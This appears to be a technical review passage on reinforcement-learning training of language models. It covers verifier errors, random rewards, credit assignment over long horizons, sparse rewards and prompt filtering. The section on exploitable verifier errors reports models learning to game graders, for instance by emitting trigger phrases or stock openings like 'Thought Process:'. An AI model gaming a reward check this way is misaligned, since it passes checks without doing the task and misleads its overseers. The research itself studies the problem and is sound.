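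Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predict a penalty of $1/J$ rather than $1/J^2$, so training with $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps. They analyse the average GRPO update at a fixed learning rate, which leaves out the noise from limited batches. If the batch is far larger than the noise scale, a higher learning rate could in principle make up for even that delay. The $1/J^2$ rule applies to batches in which noise dominates.

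The rule also assumes that errors leave the variance unchanged, which is reasonable at a pass rate of 50% but not on hard problems. If only 1% of answers are right and both error rates are 10%, the verifier passes 10.8% of all answers, and more than nine in ten of those are wrong. The variance of the reward is then almost ten times as high as with a perfect verifier. If right and wrong answers produce gradients of similar size, the learner needs about 15 times as many samples, rather than the 1.6 times that the rule predicts.

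### Testing the formula with corrupted rewards

In experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards, the formula has been better at predicting whether a model learns than how many extra samples it needs. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi describe, reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. This makes $J = 0.2$, so the formula predicts a 25-fold increase in samples. Yet Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, not far below the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. When they reversed the rewards on half the questions, so that $J = 0$, the model learned nothing, as predicted.

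This doesn't necessarily refute the 25-fold figure. A model trained on clean rewards may reach its best score long before the run ends, leaving a much slower learner time to catch up. A proper test would compare how many samples each run took to reach the same score.

Other models were less tolerant of errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, although $J$ was still 0.4. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data and penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. Either choice can turn a delay in learning into a lower final score.

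False passes also do more damage than false failures. In a programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, the model scored 20.8% with clean rewards. With $J = 0.3$, it scored 16.0% when most errors were false failures and 14.6% when most were false passes. One would expect this on hard problems, where there are many more wrong answers than right ones, so the verifier has more chances to pass one by mistake.

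Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on how the model wrote its answer. Their verifier passed 20% of wrong answers. It failed 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, so $J$ was 0.75 or 0.35. Training lowered the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model across six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, although the formula predicts only slower learning when $J$ is positive. An adjusted update, which reweights the rewards according to the false-failure rate, raised the score to 31.9% with the same kind of errors, so the rewards still contained useful information that the standard update did not use well.

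### Errors that the policy can exploit

Random errors in the reward average out over enough samples because a wrong answer that passes by luck has no feature that would help another wrong answer pass. A systematic error depends on a feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular phrase. If the policy can produce that feature, training teaches it to do so.

Suppose 1% of a model's wrong answers contain a phrase that the verifier always accepts, and the verifier is otherwise perfect. Then $J$ is 0.99, so the formula predicts only 2% more samples. But every answer with the phrase gets a reward of 1. If the average reward is 0.3, these answers have an advantage of 0.7, and each update makes the phrase more common. The false-pass rate then climbs from 1% towards 100%. Collecting more data makes this worse, because the policy learns to use the phrase more reliably.

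Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues planted errors like this in arithmetic tasks. When the word "python" triggered a false pass, the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean rewards. When the trigger was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the gain in expected reward was too small.

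Models learn to exploit such weaknesses in real verifiers too. One language-model judge tended to accept answers with stock openings, and after a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers.

A systematic error is much less harmful if the policy can't learn to trigger it. In one study, incomplete tests for programming problems passed some faulty programs, which raised the training reward by about 8 points. Accuracy on separate problems hardly changed, and these wrong passes did not become more common over 800 steps.

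Once a policy has learned to exploit the verifier, it won't reach the target accuracy however many more samples it gets, so the extra cost comes from fixing the verifier. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they used the perfect verifier every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In another study, adding a language model to a rule-based checker raised training time by about 26% and improved accuracy by 2.3 points.

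The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the survey's 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors for agents on long tasks, where checking the result is often harder.

### Better scores from random rewards

If a program assigns rewards at random, $J$ is zero and the model should learn nothing. But when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards in the 2025 *Spurious Rewards* experiments, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and that most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

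Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit each update. They argued that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, and that this Qwen model already had a useful tendency to reason in the style of computer code.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, which is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The prompt format also matters. Qwen scored much lower with its official chat template, and much of its apparent improvement in training only restored the score it had without the template.

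*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a small gain on LiveMathBench, a benchmark it treats as uncontaminated, but the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests the gain did not depend on the accuracy of the rewards.

Memorisation may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that researchers had found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500. It argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly reduces the variety of a model's outputs, which can help an already strong model. It also reports gains for models outside the Qwen family.

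*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removed the mathematical content by training an OLMo model on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. The results differed greatly depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the tokens. According to the paper, the instruction can bring out a useful behaviour that the model already has, and some of the random updates then reinforce it.

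On MATH-500, random rewards reproduced about 74% of the 29.1-point gain that Qwen made with correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but a training run with random rewards is a useful control. If only the remaining 7.7 points came from information in the correct rewards, each of those points cost nearly four times as much as the full gain would suggest.

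## Assigning credit over many steps

Even a perfect verifier gives a 10,000-token answer a single score, although some tokens contributed far more to the result than others. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a reward. The simplest method credits each action with all the reward that follows it. This is right on average, but later events add noise, which grew roughly in proportion to the horizon in Hilton and colleagues' version of the digit task. A learner can instead count the reward from the next few steps and use its value function to estimate the rest, which replaces much of that noise with the value function's errors.

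### Between one step and the whole episode

Suppose a StarPilot player dodges a shot and survives for another 500 frames. The return after the dodge includes 500 frames of luck, but its average over many games is the value of dodging under the current policy, so it is unbiased. The one-step temporal-difference target, $r + \gamma V(s')$, includes only one frame of luck. But if the forecast $V(s')$ is 2 points too high, the target is also about 2 points too high, and playing more games from the same situation doesn't average that error away.

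An *n-step target* uses $n$ real rewards before it turns to the forecast:

$$\text{n-step target} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k} \; + \; \gamma^n\, V(s_{t+n})$$

This is the one-step target when $n = 1$ and the full return when $n$ reaches the end of the episode. A larger $n$ makes the target noisier and less dependent on the forecast.

PPO programs usually blend many values of $n$ through *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which starts from the value function's error at each step:

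$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Each $\delta$ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the forecast. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later errors lose weight. The estimate is just $\delta_t$ at $\lambda = 0$ and the whole discounted return minus $V(s_t)$ at $\lambda = 1$, where the forecasts in the middle cancel. Values in between give a weighted average of n-step estimates. In a long episode, the average $n$ is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 20 steps for $\lambda = 0.95$.

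Lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ also shrinks later terms, but it changes the goal by making later rewards count for less, whereas lowering $\lambda$ changes only the estimate. If the value function were exact, every $\lambda$ would give the right advantage on average. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an unexpected reward 100 steps later has a weight of 37% at $\lambda = 1$ but 0.2% at $\lambda = 0.95$. At the lower $\lambda$, the learner therefore depends on its value function to reflect progress when it happens. OpenAI Five's value function may have done this when the team picked up the item that revives a player.

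### How small errors add up

A value function trained on one-step targets learns each forecast from the next one. Suppose there is no discounting and the network misses every target by a small error $e$ in the same direction. The last forecast is then wrong by $e$, the one before it is wrong by $2e$, and the forecast for the first state of an $H$-step task is wrong by $H \cdot e$. With n-step targets, the error is added only about $H/n$ times, so the first forecast is wrong by about $(H/n) \cdot e$. The table uses $H = 1{,}024$ and $e = 0.01$.

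| $n$ | Links in the chain | Error at the start, all in one direction | Typical error at the start, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10.24 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 64 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of links. Q-learning tends towards the worse case because its target uses the highest estimate among the possible actions, which is often too high. A discount factor limits the total error to $e/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 for $\gamma = 0.99$, but it also gives almost no weight to rewards many hundreds of steps away.

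Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show that the errors add up exactly in a task without randomness. The true values satisfy $Q_t = r_t + Q_{t+1}$, while the learned values miss this equation by a residual $e_t$. Subtracting the two equations shows that $e_t$ is the error in the value at step $t$ minus the error at step $t+1$. If the learner knows the final value, the residuals from step $t$ to the end add up to the whole error at step $t$. The training loss measures only the size of the individual residuals, so it can be very low even when the early values are badly wrong.

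Longer targets have a drawback when the learner trains on old data. Suppose a recorded robot grasps a cube well and then drops it. A one-step target values the grasp by what the current policy could do next, but a ten-step target blames the grasp for the drop. Researchers call learning from another policy's actions *off-policy* learning, and Xu and colleagues give an approximate formula for the resulting trade-off:

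$$\text{squared error at the start} \approx \frac{H}{n}L + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2$$

$L$ is the average squared residual, and $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage of the recorded actions, which is negative if they are worse than the learner's own. With $H = 1{,}024$ and $L = 0.0001$, one-step targets give an error of 0.32. If the recorded actions are worse by an average of 0.0001 points each, 64-step targets reduce the error to 0.11. If they are worse by 0.001 points each, the same targets raise it to 1.01. So the best $n$ depends on the quality of the data and may differ between parts of a recording.

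### A billion time steps of robot data

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data and larger networks could overcome this problem. They used four simulated robot tasks: rearranging eight cubes, solving two sizes of the button puzzle Lights Out, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. The learner trained *offline*, from recordings alone, and received a reward only for reaching the goal. The datasets ranged from one million to one billion time steps, up to 1,000 times the usual size.

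They removed as many other difficulties as they could. The learner got exact positions instead of camera images, and the recordings came from scripts that moved around widely. When the tasks had fewer objects, data from the same scripts was enough for near-perfect performance, so exploration and a shortage of data were unlikely to be the obstacle.

Park and colleagues tried four standard methods. None solved all the tasks, even with a billion time steps, and all four failed completely on the eight cubes. Scores often levelled off far below 100%. They then enlarged the network of one method 35-fold, to 591 million parameters. The larger network took eight days to train and did somewhat better on some tasks, but it mastered none of the hard ones. Changing the learning rate, batch size, architecture and other settings did no better.

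To isolate the effect of the horizon, they built a "combination lock" with $H$ states in a row and two actions in each. The right action moves the learner forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The learner loses a point at every step until the lock opens. They varied $H$ from 256 to 4,096 and trained DQN with 1-step and 64-step targets on data that covered every state and action.

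The two versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the values learned from 1-step targets were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal. Performance with 1-step targets also fell faster as the lock got longer. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all, whereas 64-step targets worked much better with the original network.

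Shorter horizons helped on the robot tasks too. Park and colleagues added n-step targets to one of the standard methods and left the network and objective otherwise unchanged. Its final scores rose on many of the tasks, so the benefit was not only faster learning. They also split the policy into two levels, one to choose a nearby subgoal and one to choose the movements towards it. On the task with eight cubes, no method without this split scored above zero. SHARSA, their method that shortens the horizon for both the values and the policy, was the only one with non-trivial success on all four tasks, though it did not reach 100% on all of them.

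Errors in the value function can't be the whole explanation, because plain imitation, which has no value function, also failed. Park and colleagues attribute the rest of the failure to the policy. The right next movement towards a distant goal can depend on the layout of the entire maze, so it is harder to learn than how to reach a nearby point.

### Whether Q-learning scales

In the blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park concluded more broadly that current Q-learning does not extend well to tasks that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions. AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and reinforcement learning for language models all rely on fresh experience from the current policy, and Park knew of no success on that scale for one-step temporal-difference learning. Policy-gradient methods suffer less from accumulated error because with GAE they don't have to pass values back one step at a time,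 but their estimates are noisier.

Avoiding the error this way can also require more experience. Q-learning can train on the same recordings many times, whereas policy-gradient methods must keep collecting new episodes. This is practical when a computer generates the episodes, but Park estimates that a real robot would need more than several months to collect as many samples as a language model uses in this kind of training.

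Park also pointed out that n-step targets and two-level policies shorten the horizon only by a constant factor. With 64-step targets, a task 64 times as long needs a chain of as many targets as the original task did with one-step targets.

Two methods from 2026 suggest that fairly small changes to Q-learning can help a lot. One of them, *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026), uses recorded sequences as limits on the value estimates instead of as targets. If a recording earned 8 points and ended in a state worth 5, the best policy must be able to get at least 13 from the start, ignoring discounting and luck. A penalty raises the starting estimate if it is 10 but leaves it alone if it is 15, since the best policy may do better than the recording. A second penalty lowers later estimates that would imply an impossibly good start. A bad recorded action therefore doesn't lower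 the estimated value of a good one before it.

On the giant humanoid maze, one-step learning never reached the goal in five tasks. N-step learning reached it 38.4% of the time with $n = 4$ and 6.1% with $n = 64$. The new method, using sequences of 64 steps, reached it 75.7% of the time. Every reward in this maze was −1 or 0, so no true value could be positive. Yet in 14 of 15 one-step runs, the average estimate rose above zero and kept growing.

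The penalties reuse numbers the program has already computed, and they slowed each update by 4.7% on average. In the main comparisons, which used 8-step sequences, Abraham and colleagues gave each method the same number of passes through the value network per update. Their separate tests of longer sequences did not hold compute fixed, because longer sequences put more data into each update. But giving one-step learning larger batches did not help it in the same way.

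Xu and colleagues' method decides at each step whether to follow a recording. It samples a few alternative actions from an imitation policy and continues through the recorded action only if the value network scores it at least as high as every alternative. Otherwise, it uses a one-step target. With the same number of targets per update, this method averaged 74% success across six groups of robot tasks, compared with 49% for 8-step learning, the best conventional method.

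The method used only one step for 77% of its targets, two steps for 17%, and never more than six of the sixteen available. A few well-chosen extensions were enough for a large gain, which weakens the idea that Q-learning needs long targets everywhere. Comparing each recorded action with 16 alternatives instead of 4 took more computation, yet success on a set of test tasks fell from 60% to 46%. With 16 alternatives, even a recorded action of typical quality beats all of them only one time in 17, so the method becomes close to one-step learning.

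Xu and colleagues also repeated the combination-lock experiment. When the lock became eight times as long, the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold. The formula $H \cdot e$ allows only an eightfold increase if $e$ stays the same, so the residuals must have grown too. Every run had a million updates, which may have been too few for the learner to finish passing values back along the longest locks.

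These results contradict a strong version of Park's claim, that Q-learning needs an entirely new objective for long tasks, but they support the diagnosis that errors accumulate over the horizon. The hardest tasks remain unresolved. On the giant maze, Xu and colleagues' method reached only 28%, while Abraham and colleagues reported 75.7%, so the outcome depends heavily on the training set-up as well as the method.

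### One score for every token

Language-model training mostly uses policy gradients, which avoid long chains of forecasts but rely on noisy whole-episode returns. GRPO subtracts a baseline from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same problem, as Liu and colleagues explain. If two of eight answers are right, every token in a right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. When an answer has nine sound steps and a slip at the end, the update therefore makes all ten steps less likely. Over many answers, the sound steps appear in successes more often than the slip does, so the updates are right on average but less precise.

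Suppose an answer has ten steps and a 50% chance of success, and the baseline is 0.5. The final score gives every step an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, which is 0.25 when squared. With an exact value function, each step's advantage would be the change it makes to the chance of success. The ten changes add up to the same +0.5 or −0.5. Since earlier changes don't predict later ones, their squares add up to 0.25 on average, or 0.025 per step. If all the steps have gradients of similar size, exact credit reduces the variance about tenfold. With 100 steps, it would reduce it about a hundredfold.

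*Step-level grading* tries to get this benefit by scoring each step directly. It is easiest where a program can identify the right move. According to *VPR Qwen3 4B Sudoku*, Hugging Face's documentation for a model by Yuan, Xu and colleagues, the training relies on such task-specific signals, and the model's performance outside the documented tasks has not been established. For open-ended work, a person or another model has to judge the steps, which costs more and gives the policy more opportunities to exploit the grader's mistakes.

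A program can also estimate the value of a partial answer by stopping after each step, having the model finish the answer several times, and counting the successes. These extra *rollouts* require no step-level grader or value network, but they use many tokens. In the ten-step example, nine continuations from each of the nine intermediate points add 40.5 times the length of the original answer. The estimates are also noisy. If each step reveals about the same amount about the outcome, the average squared advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.05, a fivefold reduction in variance for about 41 times as many tokens.

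The gap is smaller in FLOPs, because the program generates the continuations but doesn't train on them. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes about a quarter of the computation of generating it and training on it. The extra rollouts then multiply the computation by about 11, which is still twice the benefit, so using the same compute for ordinary answers would reduce the noise more. Changing the number of continuations doesn't make them worthwhile in this example. They could still be useful when problems are scarce, or when the original batch is so large that more answers would hardly speed up training.

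For agents, a natural compromise is *turn-level credit*, which gives one advantage to each whole message or action. An agent that takes 30 turns of 500 tokens writes 15,000 tokens, but a value function needs to estimate value at only 30 points, one per turn. The extra computation is small if the turns are the decisions that matter. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao et al., 2026) combines several scales by training an agent on pairs of better and worse behaviour, including groups of consecutive actions. It reports better results than earlier methods on three agent benchmarks. A higher score alone doesn't establish that finer credit saves compute, since the same compute might have been used to run more episodes.

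Treating several actions as one decision can also go wrong. In robot tasks tested by Xu and colleagues, a method that chose eight movements at a time reached 100% on a task with two cubes but 0% in both humanoid mazes. They suggest this is because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the length of the group, and because the robot can't correct itself until the group ends. A language-model agent would face a similar problem if one decision covered several commands and the first one failed.

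Liu and colleagues report a 3.8-fold saving in total compute over GRPO. In their method, the advantage of each token is its own score minus the average score over the answer, so later tokens affect it only through that average, which is the same for every token. In effect, the horizon is one token, and long-term consequences enter mainly through the lessons the model writes about its own attempt. The method reached 64.7% on WebShop, an online-shopping test, and 31.2% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs. Liu and colleagues caution that the method provides feedback on every token without determining precisely which one caused the outcome. The saving may therefore come partly from the content of the lessons rather than from better credit assignment.

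Changing the order of the training tasks may avoid some of this work. *h1* (2025) describes a curriculum that chains school-level maths questions together and lengthens the chains in stages, rewarding only the final result. In its theoretical analysis, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with chain length when training directly on long chains, but only polynomially with the curriculum, which also provides a signal comparable to rewards at every step.

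### Varying only the length of the task

Long tasks usually differ from short ones in more than length, which makes it hard to tell whether length is the problem. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that share the same rules and kind of reasoning but need different numbers of actions. Increasing the number of actions was enough to make training severely unstable. They attribute this to poor credit assignment and the difficulty of finding successful sequences of actions.

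Kim and colleagues used Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a short summary of the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, with checks on a 4-billion-parameter model, and the number of empty cells set the horizon in Sudoku. Varying the length of one puzzle is a better test of length than comparing a board game with a robot. But a Sudoku with more empty cells also has fewer clues, so the design works only if the individual moves stay about equally hard.

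Letting the agent bundle several steps into a single action and dividing the task into subgoals made training more stable and improved the results. According to labindex, training eventually collapsed again when it returned to the longer horizon. The study therefore supports the same remedy as Park and colleagues' work, although it used policies that write text and a very different kind of training.

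Kim and colleagues also found that models trained with shorter horizons did better on longer versions of the task, an effect they call horizon generalisation. If this holds widely, much of the cost of long episodes is avoidable. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the effect has limits. It used tasks in which a model had to insert items into a data structure one after another. Reinforcement learning on single insertions brought only marginal gains on long chains of insertions, while training on chains improved performance on both. A model may need to practise on chains to learn to keep track of the results of its earlier steps.

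Better credit assignment can't fix all failures on long tasks. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) used supervised training that provided the correct action at every step, which left no credit to assign. After training on 4-step tasks, Qwen3-1.7B completed all of them, but only 25% of 8-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Even when given a correct history, the model chose the right action only 68.8% of the time in the second half of the 8-step tasks. If errors were independent, it would get all four of those steps right about 22% of the time, close to the measured 25%. From the fifth step of the 16-step tasks onward, its accuracy was 50.4%. By the same calculation, it would get all twelve of those steps right about once in 4,000 attempts.

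## Finding any reward at all

A model that completes a task once in 4,000 attempts earns no reward in almost every episode, so it has to find a reward before credit assignment matters. If only success is rewarded and the policy always fails, every reward is zero and so is the average. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy-gradient update doesn't change the network. More episodes don't help unless one of them succeeds. Supervised learning doesn't have this problem, because training on a label raises the probability of the right answer however small it was.

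### A chain of fifty choices

Suppose a task consists of 50 choices in a row, each between a right and a wrong option, and gives a reward of 1 only if all 50 choices are right. A policy that makes each choice correctly with probability $q$ succeeds with probability $q^{50}$, so its first reward takes $1/q^{50}$ episodes on average.

| Chance of getting each choice right | Pass rate | Average episodes to first success |
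|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about $10^{-15}$ | about $10^{15}$ |
| 0.8 | 0.0014% | 70,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.52% | 194 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 1.7 |

Only the starting policy differs between rows. If pre-training raises the chance of making each choice correctly from 0.5 to 0.9, it cuts the wait for the first reward by a factor of nearly six trillion. A formula based only on the task's size and length can't account for this, but Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon can.

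The same arithmetic makes estimates sensitive to small errors. If success takes 50 correct choices in a row, a forecaster who puts the chance of getting each one right at 0.9 when it is really 0.8 will underestimate the average number of attempts needed for the first success by a factor of about 360.

Progress speeds up once successes begin. If training raises the chance of making each choice correctly from 0.90 to 0.91, the average wait for a success falls from 194 episodes to 112, and the extra successes then raise that chance further. The learning curve for such a task can therefore stay flat for a long time and then climb steeply.

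### Groups of attempts that give no gradient

GRPO compares several attempts at the same prompt, so it gets no signal when they all fail or all succeed. Every reward then equals the group's average. With a pass rate of $p$ and $k$ attempts, the probability of such a group is

$$p^k + (1-p)^k$$

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
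| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |

Larger groups waste fewer prompts, but they don't make successes more common. At a pass rate of 1%, 64 attempts contain 0.64 successes on average, whether they form one group or eight.

The network can still change when the rewards give no signal, because many programs add a *KL penalty*, which pulls the policy back towards the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems on which a small Qwen model's 512 attempts were either all correct or all incorrect. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates.

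When a hard prompt produces a success, GRPO gives that success extra weight by dividing by the standard deviation. One success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each success in a group with four. This helps only if the prompt produces a success at all. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight, hard prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. But 22% of the hard prompts contributed at least as often as the average prompt in a set that the model learned well, and the model still improved slowly on them. So a shortage of usable groups explains only part of the difficulty.

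### Filtering prompts and counting the discarded attempts

The most direct remedy is to discard the useless groups. The training recipe in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops every prompt whose attempts all got the same reward and keeps generating until the batch is full. This step, added last after several other changes to GRPO, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. The full recipe surpassed the 47% scored by a comparable DeepSeek model in half as many training steps.

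Counting steps can make this kind of filtering look more efficient than it is, because the count includes only the attempts that survive. Suppose every prompt has a pass rate of 5% and the program makes eight attempts at each. To fill a batch of 512 prompts, it has to try about 1,520 prompts and generate about 12,200 answers, of which only 4,096 are used in the step. Even if filtering halves the number of steps, the model generates about 50% more answers in total than it would without filtering.

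The extra answers don't necessarily take extra time. Yu and colleagues report that filtering shortened their training overall. They point out that when a program waits for a whole batch to finish, a few very long answers take up most of the time, so additional shorter ones can run alongside. Filtering can save time on such a system, but someone who pays for each generated token would still pay for the extra answers.

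Other tests have been less favourable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with eight attempts per prompt, filtering substantially increased computation without improving accuracy. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) found that plain GRPO did better than the filtered version in a small-scale comparison.

The choice of filter also affects which problems the model learns from. With eight attempts per prompt, the filter keeps a prompt with a 1% pass rate 8% of the time, and one with a 50% pass rate 99% of the time. According to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), this concentrates training on problems of middling difficulty. Its method varies the number of attempts so that hard prompts get more. *ReNCE* (2026) got better results by keeping only prompts on which at least half the attempts failed. It also permanently removed prompts with a pass rate above 80%, which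 saves the compute needed to try them again.

An engineer can avoid generating the discarded answers by predicting which prompts will be useless. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains an estimator to pick prompts of intermediate difficulty before the model attempts them, while *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops generating unpromising groups of answers partway through. The token savings depend on how accurate the predictions are, and a wrong prediction can discard the rare group that contains a success.

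### Easier problems, hints and partial credit

Filtering can't help if the model fails every prompt. Prakash and Buvanesh studied this case in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), using a puzzle about a star-shaped network. Ten branches of ten nodes lead out from the centre, and the model gets a list of connections and must write out the path to a named endpoint. A model that copied out a random branch correctly would succeed one time in ten. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model they started from never succeeded, so it evidently couldn't even copy out a branch reliably.

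Four methods stayed at zero reward: a plain policy-gradient method, one that encourages varied attempts, and two that score each step of an answer. Yet all four could learn a smaller puzzle on which the model began with a success rate of about 20%. The step-scoring methods estimate each step's value from sampled continuations, so when every continuation fails, every step gets a value of zero. Sampling these continuations made each iteration about five times slower, and training for about five times as long didn't help.

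Stronger models could complete the puzzle, so Prakash and Buvanesh also used them to generate the continuations. About half the steps then received a non-zero score, but the model being trained often degenerated into repeating characters because the continuations came from a policy too different from its own.

Adding easier puzzles to the training set solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. When half the training set had five branches of five nodes, the model learned the original puzzle too. Puzzles that were too easy did not work. With only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop, and with branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so an engineer may not need to know the right difficulty in advance, though some computation is then spent on puzzles that don't help. The experiment covers only one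 small model and one puzzle, and the method requires easier versions that the model can sometimes solve.

A hint can make a hard problem easier. In the chain of 50 choices, if a hint supplies the first 40, random guessing gets the remaining ten right once in 1,024 attempts. After the learner has learned those ten, the hint can supply only the first 30, and the next success again takes about 1,024 attempts. Five such stages take about 5,000 attempts to produce their first successes, plus the training within each stage, compared with $10^{15}$ attempts without hints.

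Guiding a model with part of a solution requires that somebody already has one. *POPE* (2026) uses the openings of human-written solutions to guide the model's attempts. It avoids training the model to imitate those solutions, because repeated imitation makes the model memorise them and leaves too little variety for later exploration. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) similarly has the model continue from recorded solutions, and excludes the recorded part from the gradient. It also trains on the original problems without hints, since success with a hint is useful only if it carries over to attempts without one.

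A hint less specific than a partial solution may work better. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) gave the model various suggested strategies, which did not have to contain correct reasoning. This method averaged a 43.8% pass rate on the test problems, compared with 41.5% for partial solutions, even when the researchers chose the best partial-solution length for each benchmark.

Partial credit can also provide a training signal when a model never fully solves a task. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles in a programming language they had invented. The model initially solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and it made no progress when only complete solutions were rewarded. They then rewarded the fraction of test cases a program passed, which helped for about 100 steps before progress stalled, with complete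 solutions still extremely rare.

But when they switched from that point to the success-only reward, the model eventually learned to solve the whole family of puzzles. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, or about 350,000 attempts at 768 per step, and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. An engineer who stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that the method didn't work.

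Test cases worked where step scores had failed because a program can pass some tests without passing all of them, whereas the step scores in the network puzzle depended entirely on complete successes. However, *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) found that adding intermediate rewards to a task can lower the success rate. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, mentions one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma recommends giving partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero, and making the reward depend on correctness once the model starts to exploit it.

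An *exploration bonus* is a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it requires neither a solution nor a way to grade partial ones. If a wrong choice ends the episode in the 50-step chain, each right choice leads somewhere new and earns the bonus. A learner that remembered every outcome would guess wrong at about 25 of the 50 choices, so it would finish the chain in about 26 episodes. It is hard to decide what counts as unfamiliar. Almost every long text is new, even if it is useless, so a language model could collect a simple novelty bonus forever without getting closer to an answer.

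### New solutions or likelier ones

Researchers disagree about whether reward training finds solutions that the starting model lacks or mainly makes its existing ones more likely. Most of the evidence uses *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model's pass rate on a problem is $p$, its chance of solving that problem at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

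Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, the share of problems that a 32-billion-parameter model solved at least once was about 9 percentage points higher before training than after. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

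Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, if the original model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's score at large $k$, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, the model had reached at least one answer by correct reasoning. They tried six reward-training algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions raised the score at every $k$.

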